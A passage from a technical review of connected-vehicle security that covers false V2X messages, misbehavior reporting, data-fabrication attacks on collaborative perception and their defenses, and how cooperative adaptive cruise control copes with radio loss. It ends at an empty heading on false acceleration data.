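Waiting for more evidence doesn't protect against a false message that can cause harm on its own. If a car brakes as soon as it receives a false braking warning, a second message would arrive too late to prevent the harm.

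### From false message to crash

Detection scores also don't measure how false messages affect traffic. A car may ignore a false message that its detector missed, or brake hard in response to one that the detector flagged too late.

The U.S. Department of Transportation sponsored a traffic signal controller that set its timings from cars' status messages. In tests at real intersections, it cut total delay by 26.6%. An early study of the effects of false reports, *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018), simulated one authenticated car reporting a false position and speed to this controller. The false reports raised total delay by as much as 68.1%, making it 23.4% higher than without the controller. In a simulation based on an hour of filmed traffic, queues blocked whole approaches to the intersection, and 22%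 of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally took half a minute.

One false report could have a large effect, even though the controller typically planned for more than 100 vehicles. Limited computing power restricted how far ahead it could plan, which gave the last car to arrive a large influence on the timings. When fewer than 95% of cars had V2X, the controller also used messages from the equipped cars to estimate where the others were, so one false report could distort its estimate of many cars. Better detection would help, and so would a controller that gave each report less influence.

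Chen and colleagues recommended using sensors controlled by the road operator to catch false reports. USDOT's *Integrate Reconstruction Networks and Adaptive Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), which summarizes newer work by a team that includes two of the same researchers, also recommends roadside sensing as an independent check. A roadside sensor covering the road behind the truck could check reports for the waiting car if the sensor's operator sent the results over the radio.

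In November 2026, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues presented a simulation framework in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*. Cars in the simulation act on false messages, and the messages they send next reflect their new movements. The framework includes 76 types of attack in nine groups. The researchers simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 others changed speed in response to messages. They ran the simulation once without attacks, once for each group and once with all the groups combined.

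The run without attacks had 66 collisions, and the one with false speeds and related motion data had 105. In one of those 105, a stationary car reported a speed of 166 km/h. The car behind it accelerated in response and hit it two seconds later at 24 km/h. A check against a plausible top speed for that road might have rejected the first false message. The consistency check would have needed a second message, and because the simulated cars sent only one a second, that would have left very little time to brake.

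False data also affected cars that never acted on it directly. In another run, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and car A began to move. Car A broadcast its new speed, and car B accelerated in response. Checking car A's messages could not have revealed a problem, because they were true.

The collision counts are weak evidence of real crash rates. Gaber and colleagues turned off the simulator's safe-speed rule in reacting cars while they followed commands based on messages, so the cars lacked the protection that onboard sensors would give. They also ran each case only once. Collisions fell slightly in four of the nine groups, including the one with false braking warnings, so differences of a few collisions may be due to chance. Of the 105 collisions in the speed case, 17 involved a car that was acting on false data. The framework does not yet include a detector, so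 we can't tell from the results how many of those collisions detection would have prevented.

### Reporting a false sender

A car that ignores a sender of false messages protects only itself. To get the sender's certificates revoked, it has to send a report to the central misbehavior authority. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a report format, and ETSI's specification does the same for Europe. Under the European rules, a car identifies the suspect by the identity it knows and reports only observations that it can attribute to specific messages.

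INTEGRITY Security Services (2020), which sells such an authority as a service, announced that it and partner companies had tested the whole process, from detection to reporting to the revocation list. The tests showed that the parts could work together, but not how often the system would wrongly flag a car.

If every flagged message in the 50-neighbor example led to a report, a million cars in such traffic would send about five million reports a second, nearly all of them about honest cars. Cars therefore have to filter flagged messages before reporting them, and the authority has to look for corroboration before revoking a car's certificates. Even then, 5GAA expects some wrongful revocations. Other cars would disregard a wrongly revoked car's messages, leaving it no better off than a car without V2V.

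An attacker could falsely report honest cars to get their certificates revoked, or send the authority more reports than it can process.

The best protection against false accusations is evidence that the authority can check for itself. If a report contains two signed messages that put the same car in places 1 km apart at the same moment, the accuser cannot have forged them without the car's private key. The car may be faulty rather than malicious, but at least one of the messages was wrong. The authority cannot check a report that radar detected nothing at the claimed position. It could wait for more reports, provided it can tell that they don't all come from one attacker with several certificates.

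5GAA suggests making reporters accountable for what they send, so that false accusations carry a risk. But a report also reveals that the reporting car was near the suspect at a certain time, and drivers may not want their cars to send reports if that makes them easier to track. According to ETSI, the European certificate policy still left the requirements for misbehavior reporting to a future release as of January 2026.

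## Sharing sensor data, and what one dishonest car can do with it

With collaborative perception, the waiting car at the junction can learn about the hidden car even if the hidden car has no radio. Suppose 30% of vehicles have V2V and three other vehicles can see the hidden car. There is a 30% chance that the hidden car can report itself, but a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) that at least one of the four can report it. But a dishonest vehicle can now send false data about everything around it, as well as about itself.

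### Points, features and objects

An autonomous car processes sensor data in stages to produce a list of objects. Its lidar produces a cloud of points, each marking where a laser pulse hit something. A neural network converts the points into features, a grid of numbers that summarizes each small patch of road. The last part of the network uses the features to draw a box around each vehicle or person. Cars can share the output of any stage.

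In early fusion, cars share raw lidar points. The receiver adds them to its own and searches the combined cloud for objects, which can reveal a car that returned too few points to each lidar to be detected from either cloud alone. In intermediate fusion, cars share grids of features, and the receiver's network merges them. In late fusion, they share lists of detected objects, and the receiver merges boxes that overlap. If an object's confidence score was too low for either car to list it, merging the lists can't recover it.

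*V2V4Real* (2023) compared the three methods on lidar data from two cars on real roads. The scores below are average precision, which is 100 if the detector finds every vehicle and makes no false detections. A detection counts as correct if the detected box and the true one overlap on at least half of the area they cover together.

| Shared data | Size per frame | Score, no delay | Score, 100 ms delay | Score at 50–100 m, no delay |
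|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 4.8 |
| Objects | 0.003 MB | 55.0 | 50.2 | 36.2 |
| Raw points | 0.96 MB | 59.7 | 52.1 | 47.6 |
| Features (best method) | 0.20 MB | 66.5 | 58.6 | 49.1 |

Sharing helped most at long range, where one car alone detected almost nothing. Sharing features worked better than sharing raw points, although raw points contain more information. A likely reason is that the two cars' point clouds never lined up perfectly, and a network that merges features can learn to tolerate the misalignment.

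A delay of 100 ms lowered the scores by 5 to 8 points. In that time, a 4.5 m car traveling at 100 km/h moves far enough that its old and new boxes overlap by only 23%, too little to count as a correct detection. Delay is easier to correct in an object list, because the list can include each object's speed.

Errors in the sender's own position and heading shift everything it reports. A heading error of 1 degree shifts the reported position of an object 50 m away by 0.9 m. *mmCooper* (2025) used the same road data with a 100 ms delay and small errors in position and heading, and scored the methods with a stricter overlap of 70%. Sharing objects scored 17.8, compared with 24.7 for a car using only its own sensors, so even honest data can make a car's perception worse. Sharing features scored 28.8.

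### What fits on the channel

At ten frames a second, sending data of the sizes in *V2V4Real* would take about 77 Mbit/s for raw points, 16 Mbit/s for features and 0.24 Mbit/s for objects. In the C-V2X measurements by Wu and colleagues, a 0.06 MB feature message took 298 ms to deliver, a rate of about 1.6 Mbit/s, so only the object lists would fit on that link.

Wu and colleagues also tested how late delivery affects accuracy. The method with the largest messages sent 10 MB per partner, and with three partners one frame took 107 seconds to deliver. Its accuracy score fell from 0.75 with an unlimited network to 0.23, about the same as for a car driving alone. With one partner it scored 0.33. Adding partners lowered the score because they all shared the channel.

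CoSDH, the method that uses the least bandwidth, sends features only for regions where the receiver needs them. With three partners, it scored 0.73 with an unlimited network and 0.61 over C-V2X, where its data still arrived 0.9 seconds late. *Fresh, Not Full* (2026) replayed CoSDH with a similar delay and found that its score fell from 70 to 54 on one measure of accuracy and from 47 to 34 on another. Under that paper's delay model, a message a tenth of the size would arrive within the same 100 ms frame, so sending less data sooner may be better than sending all of it late.

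Object lists are small enough to avoid most of this. A list of 20 objects takes about 400 bytes, including the signature, based on the field sizes for the European message in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026). Cars send between one and ten such messages a second. In *CooperDrive* (2026), real vehicles shared object lists with an average delay of 89 ms from perception to planning.

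Object lists can still overload a busy channel, because cars in a traffic jam all report much the same objects. Under an early 2026 draft revision of the European standard, cars would give priority to the most valuable objects and list only as many as the channel has room for. A pedestrian stepping into the road would come before a parked car. But an object's value also depends on what the receiver can already detect, and the sender may not know that a truck is blocking the waiting car's view.

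### When features do not match

Another drawback of features is that their numbers have no fixed meaning outside the network that produced them. *SimBEV2X* (2026) warns of a large drop in performance when cars use different networks to extract features. According to *PEARL* (2026), even networks of the same design produce mismatched features if their makers trained them on different data. Merging badly matched features can be worse than relying on the car's own sensors alone.

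*HeteroPROMPT* (2026) divides the remedies into two groups. Engineers can retrain parts of the networks until their features match, but this takes a lot of computing and may require access to another maker's model. Or they can leave the networks unchanged and add an interpreter that translates one car's features for the other, but this increases delay.

If ten makers each had one network, translating directly between every pair would take 90 one-way interpreters. If every maker translated its features into a common format, as *GT-Space* (2026) proposes, they would need only ten adapters, but they would still have to agree on the format. *You Share Beliefs, I Adapt* (Si, Javanmardi and Tsukada, 2025) instead proposes that the receiving car train an adapter while it is in use, without labeled data or joint training beforehand. This method worked well on simulated data, but an adapter that changes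 on the road is hard to test in advance.

Object lists avoid the problem, since a box around a car means the same thing whichever network drew it. *NegoCollab* (2025) found that when cars had different networks, sharing objects was generally more accurate than sharing features if the cars knew their exact positions, but much less accurate once position errors grew. Another weakness, described in *VeriFuse* (2026), is that fixed rules for merging boxes cannot show why two cars disagree. The *VeriFuse* receiver therefore requests sensor evidence for the disputed patch of road, which takes far less bandwidth than sharing everything.

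### Inserting and hiding objects

A car's data may also conflict with other cars' data because someone has falsified it. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) is the first comprehensive study of what one dishonest participant can do. The attacker, an insider who controls one car, tried either to insert a nonexistent vehicle into another car's perception or to hide a real one. The attacker attempted each goal in 300 simulated scenarios with three to five connected cars.

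| Shared data | Inserting succeeded | Hiding succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Objects | 98.7% | 0.3% |

An attacker can easily insert a fake object into an object list by adding a box. Hiding a real object almost never worked, because the receiver keeps every box that any car reports, so one honest report is enough to keep the object on the list. When cars share points or features, the receiver's network merges all the data before it looks for objects, so false data from one car can outweigh honest data from the others.

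The researchers also collected data from three real cars at Mcity and used it to test the attacks on Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scenario, a car turning right at a green light stopped for a vehicle that did not exist. In another, a car was leaving a parking space while the attacker hid a vehicle approaching from behind. The attack on raw points failed in the last 5 of 50 frames, and the approaching vehicle became visible, but too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

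### Comparing maps of free space

Their defense, Collaborative Anomaly Detection, gives the receiver a second description of the road to compare with the first:

1. Each car divides the ground around it into free, occupied and unknown areas. An area is unknown if something blocks the lidar's view of it or if it is more than 50 m away.
2. The cars broadcast these maps, and the receiver adjusts them for the movement of traffic since each lidar scan.
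3. The receiver looks for places that one map marks as free and another as occupied. It trusts its own map over the others and treats any remaining conflicts as unknown.
4. It then checks its list of detected objects against the merged map. A detected vehicle in a free area may be an insertion, and an occupied area with no detected vehicle may mean that someone has hidden one.

The last step is needed because an attacker can also falsify their own map to match their other data. The paper reports that the defense detected 91.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 3%, although its breakdown by type of attack gives detection rates of 81% to 84%. False alarms were about 12 percentage points more common for pedestrians, whose small size makes them harder to distinguish from errors in the maps. Each map takes about 10 KB, so sending ten a second uses 0.8 Mbit/s, more than three times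 as much as the object lists in *V2V4Real*.

The defense works only if at least one honest car can see the disputed area. Suppose the truck at the junction is dishonest and reports a nonexistent car behind it. The waiting car's map marks that area as unknown, and if no other connected car can see it, nothing contradicts the truck's report. The same problem arises if the truck leaves out a real car there. In the right-turn scenario at Mcity, the defense succeeded because a third car could see where the attacker had inserted the vehicle.

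In the simulated scenarios, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the car under attack. That figure is little guide to coverage at the junction, where the waiting car needs information about traffic 50 to 300 m away and few cars may have V2V. At least two of the four vehicles in the earlier example would need V2V for one to check the other's report. If 30% of vehicles have it, the chance of that is only 35%.

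### Small shifts that add up

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied an attack that creates a much smaller discrepancy than inserting or removing a car. The attacker shifts the reported position of a real car by up to half a meter per frame.

Such shifts matter because an autonomous car links successive detections into a track, predicts where each vehicle will go and plans its own path around the prediction. In the study's "move-in" case, false data makes a car in the next lane appear to move slightly closer in each of several frames, so the receiver may predict a lane change and brake. In the "move-out" case, false data shifts a stopped car that is partly blocking the lane until it seems to be out of the way. A shift of 0.5 m per frame typically caused a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which grew to between 3 and 5 m in the predicted path.

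These shifts are too small for most earlier defenses to detect. The free-space comparison ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m², and if a car 4.5 m long appears half a meter to one side, its box covers only 2.25 m² of free ground. The shifts are also too small for defenses that compare whole feature grids, because the attack changes less than 0.04% of the grid.

The researchers first tested the attack on recorded traffic, where the receiver could not react. They counted a case as dangerous if the receiver predicted that the other car would come within 3 m.

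| | Simulated data | Real-road data |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictions | 19–50% | 7–11% |
| Attacks that earlier defenses detected | 5–13% | 4–7% |
| Attacks that the study's own defense detected | 58–84% | 49–53% |

The attack and the new defense did worse on real-road data, so the simulated results probably overstate both how dangerous the attack is and how well the defense works.

In a closed-loop simulation, where the receiving car could react, it braked needlessly in 9 of 12 move-in cases (75%), losing 52% of its speed in one second on average. In 4 of 10 move-out cases (40%), it braked late, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. With so few runs, the true rates could be anywhere from 43% to 95% for move-in cases and from 12% to 74% for move-out cases. The simulation included only two connected cars, the attacker and the receiving car, so no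 honest third car could contradict the false data.

The study's defense, PoseGuard, concentrates on objects that could change the car's driving. For each of these, the receiver compares the position it gets from the shared data with the position from its own sensors. If they disagree, it compares the features that each car sent for that small area. The detection rates in the table are at a false positive rate of 5%, which would produce a false alarm about every two seconds if the receiver checked one object ten times a second. The first two steps should reduce false alarms by ruling out most objects, but the detection tests used only the final comparison.

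The attack assumes that the attacker is an insider who knows the perception model in detail, which is realistic if all cars use the same one. Using different models may not provide much protection, since the attack on single frames also worked on a car with a different network, whose interpreter passed on the false position along with the rest of the data. The attack also assumes that the victim has a modular driving system, with separate software for perception, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not test systems in which one network does everything, or any manufacturer's own software, which may have undisclosed defenses.

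A simpler protection would be for the car to ignore shared data about vehicles that its own sensors already detect well. This would stop most of these shifts, because the attack targets vehicles close to the victim. However, the car would need a reliable way to determine what its sensors detect well, and the researchers consider this an open problem.

### Consensus and trust scores

A receiver can also try to work out which cars are dishonest, rather than checking individual objects. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* describes one such method, ROBOSAC, which merges data from random subsets of the other cars and compares each result with what the receiver detects alone. If a subset's result agrees, the receiver treats those cars as honest. With one dishonest car among five, there is a 60% chance that both cars in a random pair are honest, so the receiver usually finds an honest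 pair within a few tries. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that ROBOSAC caught at most 5% of their single-frame attacks, because a slightly shifted car still looks normal.

ROBOSAC also assumes that the receiver's own sensors are reliable. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and compares each new result with the previous frame instead. Traffic changes little in a tenth of a second, so the similarity between honest frames averaged about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results that included an attacker's data rarely scored above 0.3.

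In each frame, the receiver splits the cars into two groups and checks each group's merged result. If there are *k* dishonest cars, the chance that a random group contains none of them is about 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>, so the receiver can estimate *k* from the share of checks that pass. If a quarter pass, there are probably two dishonest cars, most likely the two that have almost never been in a group that passed. The method needed about 2.5 checks per frame and restored detection precision to 79–87% of its level before the attack. It assumes that the first frame is honest and that all cars use the same model. It would probably miss half-meter shifts too, because it measures similarity by counting boxes that overlap enough to match.

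Trust scores can combine evidence from many encounters. In *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025), cars vote on each other's data over the internet. A car votes for a sender if its own sensors confirm the shared data, votes against the sender if they contradict it, and otherwise does not vote. A central authority counts the votes and tells all cars which senders to trust. Cars ignore data from an untrusted sender when deciding how to drive but keep checking it, so the sender can regain trust. The authority bans a car only after votes against it in two separate periods, which makes it harder to get an honest car banned with false votes.

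In simulations of two cities, CATS let through 230 times fewer bad messages on average than the alternatives, but blocked 4.2 times as many good ones. Cars using it vote only on what they can check, so an attacker could earn trust with accurate data about visible traffic and then lie about a place no other car can see.

### Turning a defense against an honest car

Most of these defenses treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty, but honest cars also disagree because they see the same object from different angles. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this without a radio, by putting a specially shaped object on the road that one honest car's lidar misses but other cars detect. The defense then wrongly identifies the honest car as dishonest and reduces or removes its influence.

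The attack was most effective against a defense based on trust scores, which penalized the targeted car in 88% of simulated scenarios, up from 13% without the object. Across the defenses for which the study gives such a baseline, honest cars lost trust in 9% to 37% of cases even without an attack. Excluding an honest car also reduces accuracy, as average precision fell by 5 to 11 points when the researchers removed one car from every simulated frame.

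Liu and colleagues propose that each car run the defense on its own data first and mark any area where the result looks suspicious. Other cars then leave that area out when they judge the sender's honesty. An attacker gains little by marking an area falsely, because receivers also ignore the attacker's data there. In the worst case above, this reduced how often the honest car lost trust from 88% of scenarios to 29%. But a defense sensitive enough to detect a small lie can still flag an honest difference in viewpoint as one.

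A more recent paper, *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026), disagrees about which attacks are hardest to detect. It lists small position shifts and trust poisoning among the attacks that consistency checks can often expose. It examines a harder case, in which the attacker falsifies only areas the receiver can barely verify and otherwise behaves like an honest car. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider these blind-spot attacks less dangerous because the false objects are usually far away, more than 20 m from the victim in their example. At the junction, that distance offers no protection because the danger comes from fast traffic much farther away.

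## Following closely when the radio link fails

Unlike the car waiting at the junction, which cannot see the hidden car, a car following another closely can see the one ahead. But the gap is so short that its own sensors would detect braking too late, so it relies on the radio for a few tenths of a second of warning. If the link fails, the car is already too close to depend on its sensors alone.

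### How braking travels down a line of cars

Suppose ten cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC) follow a lead car at 100 km/h, each using radar to keep a set time gap, and the lead car briefly slows by 10 km/h. If each follower slows by 10% more than the car ahead of it, the tenth slows by 26 km/h. If each slows by 10% less, the tenth slows by only 3.5 km/h. The line is string-stable only in the second case, where the disturbance shrinks from car to car.

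Whether a disturbance grows depends on how quickly each car responds. A car that copies every speed change of the car ahead one second later needs a one-second time gap to keep the disturbance from growing. When both cars have slowed by 10 km/h, the follower is 2.8 m closer, which is also how much a one-second gap shrinks at the lower speed. With a half-second gap, the same car would end up 1.4 m too close. It would have to slow further to restore the gap, and the next car would have to slow further still.

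Radio lets the following car respond sooner than radar alone. If the car ahead starts to brake at 4 m/s², it is only 0.4 m/s slower and 2 cm closer after 0.1 seconds, which a radar can hardly distinguish from measurement noise. A message can report the braking at once, and can even report the commanded acceleration before the brakes have produced it. *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings* (Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues, 2020) puts the lag between command and acceleration at 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for passenger cars. If the follower receives the commanded acceleration, its brakes can start to build up pressure at almost the same time as those of the car ahead.

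Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) lets a car follow more closely than adaptive cruise control (ACC) does. *Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2021) gives representative time gaps of 0.55 seconds for CACC and 1.2 seconds for ACC. At 100 km/h, those gaps are about 15 m and 33 m.

### Using radar to replace the missing message

A car that loses the link does not have to go straight back to ACC. In *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems, 2015), Ploeg, Semsar-Kazerooni and colleagues proposed that the car use its radar data to estimate the acceleration of the car ahead. It would do this with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with noisy measurements. The researchers calculated the shortest string-stable time gap for each way of following.

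| Source of the acceleration data | Shortest string-stable time gap | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Radio (CACC) | 0.25 s | 4.2 m |
| Estimate from radar | 1.23 s | 20.5 m |
| None (ACC) | 3.16 s | 52.7 m |

The distances leave out the few meters that cars also keep between them at a standstill.

The gap that CACC needs grows with latency, and when latency exceeds 0.44 seconds, it is better for the car to switch to the estimate, even if messages are still arriving. In the worst case worked out earlier for C-V2X, a message is almost 0.3 seconds old when the receiver uses it. Losing two messages in a row would make the latest data about 0.5 seconds old, which is above that limit.

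Ploeg and colleagues tested the fallback on the road with three cars at a time gap of 0.6 seconds, about half what the estimate needs for string stability. *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability* (Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the fallback damped disturbances better than ACC but did not make the line string-stable, because the cars did not widen their gaps. Ploeg and colleagues did not analyze intermittent loss, although the road measurements described earlier suggest that links often drop out and come back.

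### How lost messages lengthen the gap

Vegamoor and colleagues did analyze intermittent loss. In their model, the follower calculates its commanded acceleration by adding the reported acceleration of the car ahead multiplied by *K*<sub>a</sub>, the speed difference multiplied by *K*<sub>v</sub>, and the gap error multiplied by *K*<sub>p</sub>. The designer chooses these multipliers, called gains. The car's actual acceleration lags behind the command by a time *τ*. If a share *γ* of messages arrives and the car uses zero when one is missing, the reported acceleration has an average weight of *γK*<sub>a</sub>.

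To test for string stability, let the car ahead speed up and slow down in a regular rhythm. The follower's speed must not swing more widely than that of the car ahead, however fast or slow the rhythm. If *K*<sub>p</sub> is small, this sets two limits on *K*<sub>v</sub> for a time gap *h*:

- *K*<sub>v</sub> must be at least (1 − *γK*<sub>a</sub>)/*h*. Otherwise the follower responds too weakly to slow changes, drifts out of position and overshoots when it corrects the gap.
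- *K*<sub>v</sub> must be at most (1 − *γ*²*K*<sub>a</sub>²)/2*τ*. Otherwise it responds so strongly to faster changes that, with its lag, it amplifies them.

A suitable *K*<sub>v</sub> exists only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. Since 1 − *γ*²*K*<sub>a</sub>² equals (1 − *γK*<sub>a</sub>)(1 + *γK*<sub>a</sub>), the factor 1 − *γK*<sub>a</sub> cancels and leaves

*h*<sub>min</sub> = 2*τ*/(1 + *γK*<sub>a</sub>).

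A larger *K*<sub>p</sub> shifts both limits but does not make a shorter gap possible. The table shows the results for a lag of 0.5 seconds. Vegamoor and colleagues used a *K*<sub>a</sub> of 0.4, and the last column is for a car that gives the reported acceleration full weight.

| Messages received | Shortest gap, *K*<sub>a</sub> = 0.4 | Shortest gap, *K*<sub>a</sub> = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.71 s | 0.50 s |
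| 40% | 0.86 s | 0.71 s |
| None | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |

The more weight a car gives to messages, the closer it can follow and the further it has to drop back when they stop.

Vegamoor and colleagues checked the formula by simulating a lead car and five followers. The lead car braked from 90 to 58 km/h at 9 m/s². Only 40% of messages arrived, with losses occurring in bursts according to the Gilbert model. Spacing errors grew toward the back of the line at a time gap of 0.75 seconds, which would have been enough with perfect reception, but shrank at 0.9 seconds.

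The formula is weak because it depends only on the average reception rate, not on how long each interruption lasts. The proof also assumes that each loss is independent of the cars' current state, which is not true when losses come in bursts. In simulations of ten cars by Alsuhaim and colleagues, bursts of up to a second did no harm. Longer bursts required a longer following gap, which leveled off at no more than 1.5 seconds for bursts of over 30 seconds. That is fairly close to the 1.23 seconds that Ploeg and colleagues calculated for a car using the radar estimate.

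Acciani, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic String Stability of Vehicle Platoons via Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, consider stability on average too weak a requirement, because the cars in any one run can stray far from the average. They simulated a controller that was string-stable on average and reused the last value received whenever a message was missing. With 80% of messages lost, disturbances did not come close to dying out. A controller that switched to a separate set of gains for each missing message kept 14 cars string-stable at a gap of 0.25 seconds. However, the simulated radios sent 100 messages a second, and each message was lost independently of the others. With 80% lost, 20 a second still arrived on average, twice as many as a car sending ten a second could deliver over a perfect link.

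### Why the two figures for ACC differ

For a car without radio, Vegamoor and colleagues get a shortest time gap of 1.0 seconds and Ploeg and colleagues get 3.16 seconds. The difference comes mainly from the gains. Segata, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, in *On the Progressive Introduction of Heterogeneous CACC Capabilities*, give the gain on the gap error in Ploeg's controller as 0.2. With that gain and no radio term, slow disturbances grow unless the time gap is at least √(2/0.2) = 3.16 seconds. Vegamoor's formula gives the shortest gap that any choice of gains allows.

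The cars also differ, but in the other direction. Acciani and colleagues use typical values from an earlier paper by Ploeg, a lag of 0.1 seconds and a further delay of 0.2 seconds. By the rule that ACC needs a time gap of twice the total lag, such a car would need about 0.6 seconds. Segata and colleagues simulate cars with a lag of 0.5 seconds, and their ACC, which is designed for driving without radio, is string-stable at a gap of 1.2 seconds.

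The 3.16-second figure therefore shows what can happen if a car loses the radio data and keeps using gains that its designers chose for CACC. It is not evidence that ACC needs a gap that long.

### Opening the gap

Suppose a car is following at 60 km/h with a time gap of 0.25 seconds when it loses the link. To use the radar estimate, it has to increase its distance from the car ahead from about 4 m to about 20 m. It could do this in about ten seconds by slowing down at 1 m/s² for two seconds, driving 7 km/h slower than the car ahead for six seconds and then speeding up again.

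The danger is greatest just after the link fails. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment, and the follower takes 0.4 seconds to detect this and brake equally hard, the follower needs a gap of 6.7 m but has only 4.2 m, so it hits the car ahead at about 12 km/h. If the follower has already been slowing for a second when the car ahead brakes, it could stop just in time. If its brakes can manage only 6 m/s², it would need to have been slowing for a little over two seconds. The follower also has to detect that the link has failed, and Alsuhaim and colleagues have their cars wait for 300 ms of silence before switching to the estimate.

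In a longer line, opening the gaps takes much longer. With ten cars, the last has to drop back nine times 16 m, or almost 150 m, from the lead car. If every car drove 7 km/h slower than the one ahead of it, the last car would have to stop. If the last car may drive at most 18 km/h slower than the lead car, opening all the gaps takes about half a minute. Each car then drops back from the car ahead at only about 2 km/h and spends longer dangerously close to it.

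### Why string-stable cars can still collide

String stability limits how a disturbance changes from car to car, but a collision depends on whether any one gap reaches zero. The usual test adds up each car's squared error over the whole maneuver, so a follower can pass with a smaller total than the car ahead and still have a larger error at one moment. Vegamoor and colleagues prove that if the lead car's maneuver is limited in strength and duration, the largest error in a string-stable line stays below a limit that does not depend on the number of cars, though that limit may be larger than the gap between them.

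A stricter condition, called external positivity, rules out collisions in the idealized model. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Variable Time Headway for Graceful Degradation* (Böhm, Schöneberg and colleagues, 2026) requires this condition, building on earlier work by Jan Lunze. In a line of cars that meets it, a follower never slows below the new speed of the car ahead and then speeds up again, and the gap between them never falls below the standstill distance.

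Both conditions assume that every car can brake as hard as its controller commands. Suppose two cars are travelling 30 m apart at 108 km/h, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s². If the rear car starts braking half a second after the front car, it needs a gap of 34 m to avoid a collision. If the radio cuts that delay to 0.1 seconds, the rear car needs only 22 m.

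Vegamoor and colleagues simulated this problem with 10,000 emergency stops each for ACC and CACC. Six cars traveled at 108 km/h with a time gap of one second, and they drew each car's maximum braking at random from a distribution for passenger cars. The gap would have made either line string-stable if the cars had been identical, but both systems had collisions in some runs. Collisions were less common with CACC and involved fewer cars. The radio worked perfectly in every CACC run, so the comparison does not cover a link that fails during the stop.

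Very short lines of cars can also do without string stability. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which production cars stayed less than 3 m apart as they pulled away from a traffic light, with a spacing error under 20 cm. Disturbances can grow down such a line, so the method limits its length. Each car adds one to the count it receives from the car ahead and sends the new count to the car behind. A car whose count exceeds the limit changes to a gap that grows with speed. The method is meant for low speeds, where a car needs little distance to stop.

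### Matching the gap to the link

A car that always kept a gap long enough to be safe in a total radio failure would lose most of the benefit of CACC. Several studies instead vary the gap, or how the car follows, with the quality of the link.

In *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation*, Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues simulated a platoon of eight vehicles at 100 km/h. Each vehicle kept a fixed distance of 5 m from the one ahead, using messages from that vehicle and the lead vehicle. Radio traffic from 50 other vehicles caused some messages to be lost, especially toward the back, where the lead vehicle's signal was weak. After 58 seconds, the sixth vehicle hit the fifth, and the two behind also crashed. When the fixed distance was 10 m, the last vehicle crashed after about 95 seconds.

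They then added software that counted consecutive lost messages. In one setting, a vehicle widened its gap by a quarter after two losses and changed its way of following after more than two. If only the lead vehicle's messages were missing, it switched to a form of CACC that needs data only from the vehicle directly ahead, at 17 m. If that vehicle's messages were missing too, it switched to ACC at 28 m. The software prevented the crashes in both scenarios, but the lead vehicle only sped up and slowed down in a regular rhythm and never made an emergency stop.

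Alsuhaim and colleagues varied the time gap between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds according to the longest recent burst of losses. Averaged over their loss scenarios, this let about 35% more vehicles pass per hour than a fixed gap long enough for string stability. When cars shortened their gaps too quickly after the link recovered, the line could become unstable or crash, so they shortened them a few hundredths of a second at a time, starting at the front. The lead car never braked harder than 3 m/s², so these results do not cover emergency braking either.

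In work published in April 2026, Böhm and colleagues address latency rather than loss. Their cars need 1.2 seconds to adapt to a change of speed, so with data from only the car directly ahead they would need a time gap of 1.2 seconds. To keep a gap of 0.8 seconds, a car follows a weighted average of the speeds of the two cars ahead. The farther car changes speed first, so the follower can start adapting earlier.

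With no latency and gaps of 0.8 seconds between all three cars, the follower gives half the weight to each of the two cars ahead. As latency grows, it gives more weight to the farther car. At a latency of 0.4 seconds, the farther car has all the weight, so shifting weight can't compensate for any more latency. Beyond that point, the time gap has to grow by the same amount as the latency, reaching 1.0 seconds at a latency of 0.6 seconds.

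Böhm and colleagues tested this on four one-tenth-scale cars with artificial delays, and the gaps changed much as they had in simulation. But the method is guaranteed to prevent collisions only once latency and gaps have settled. They leave safety while a gap is changing to future work, along with how to tell a lasting change in latency from a brief one. The controller also regulates the distance to an imaginary car at the weighted average position, so a large disturbance farther ahead could change the real distance to the next car in unexpected ways.

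### False acceleration data

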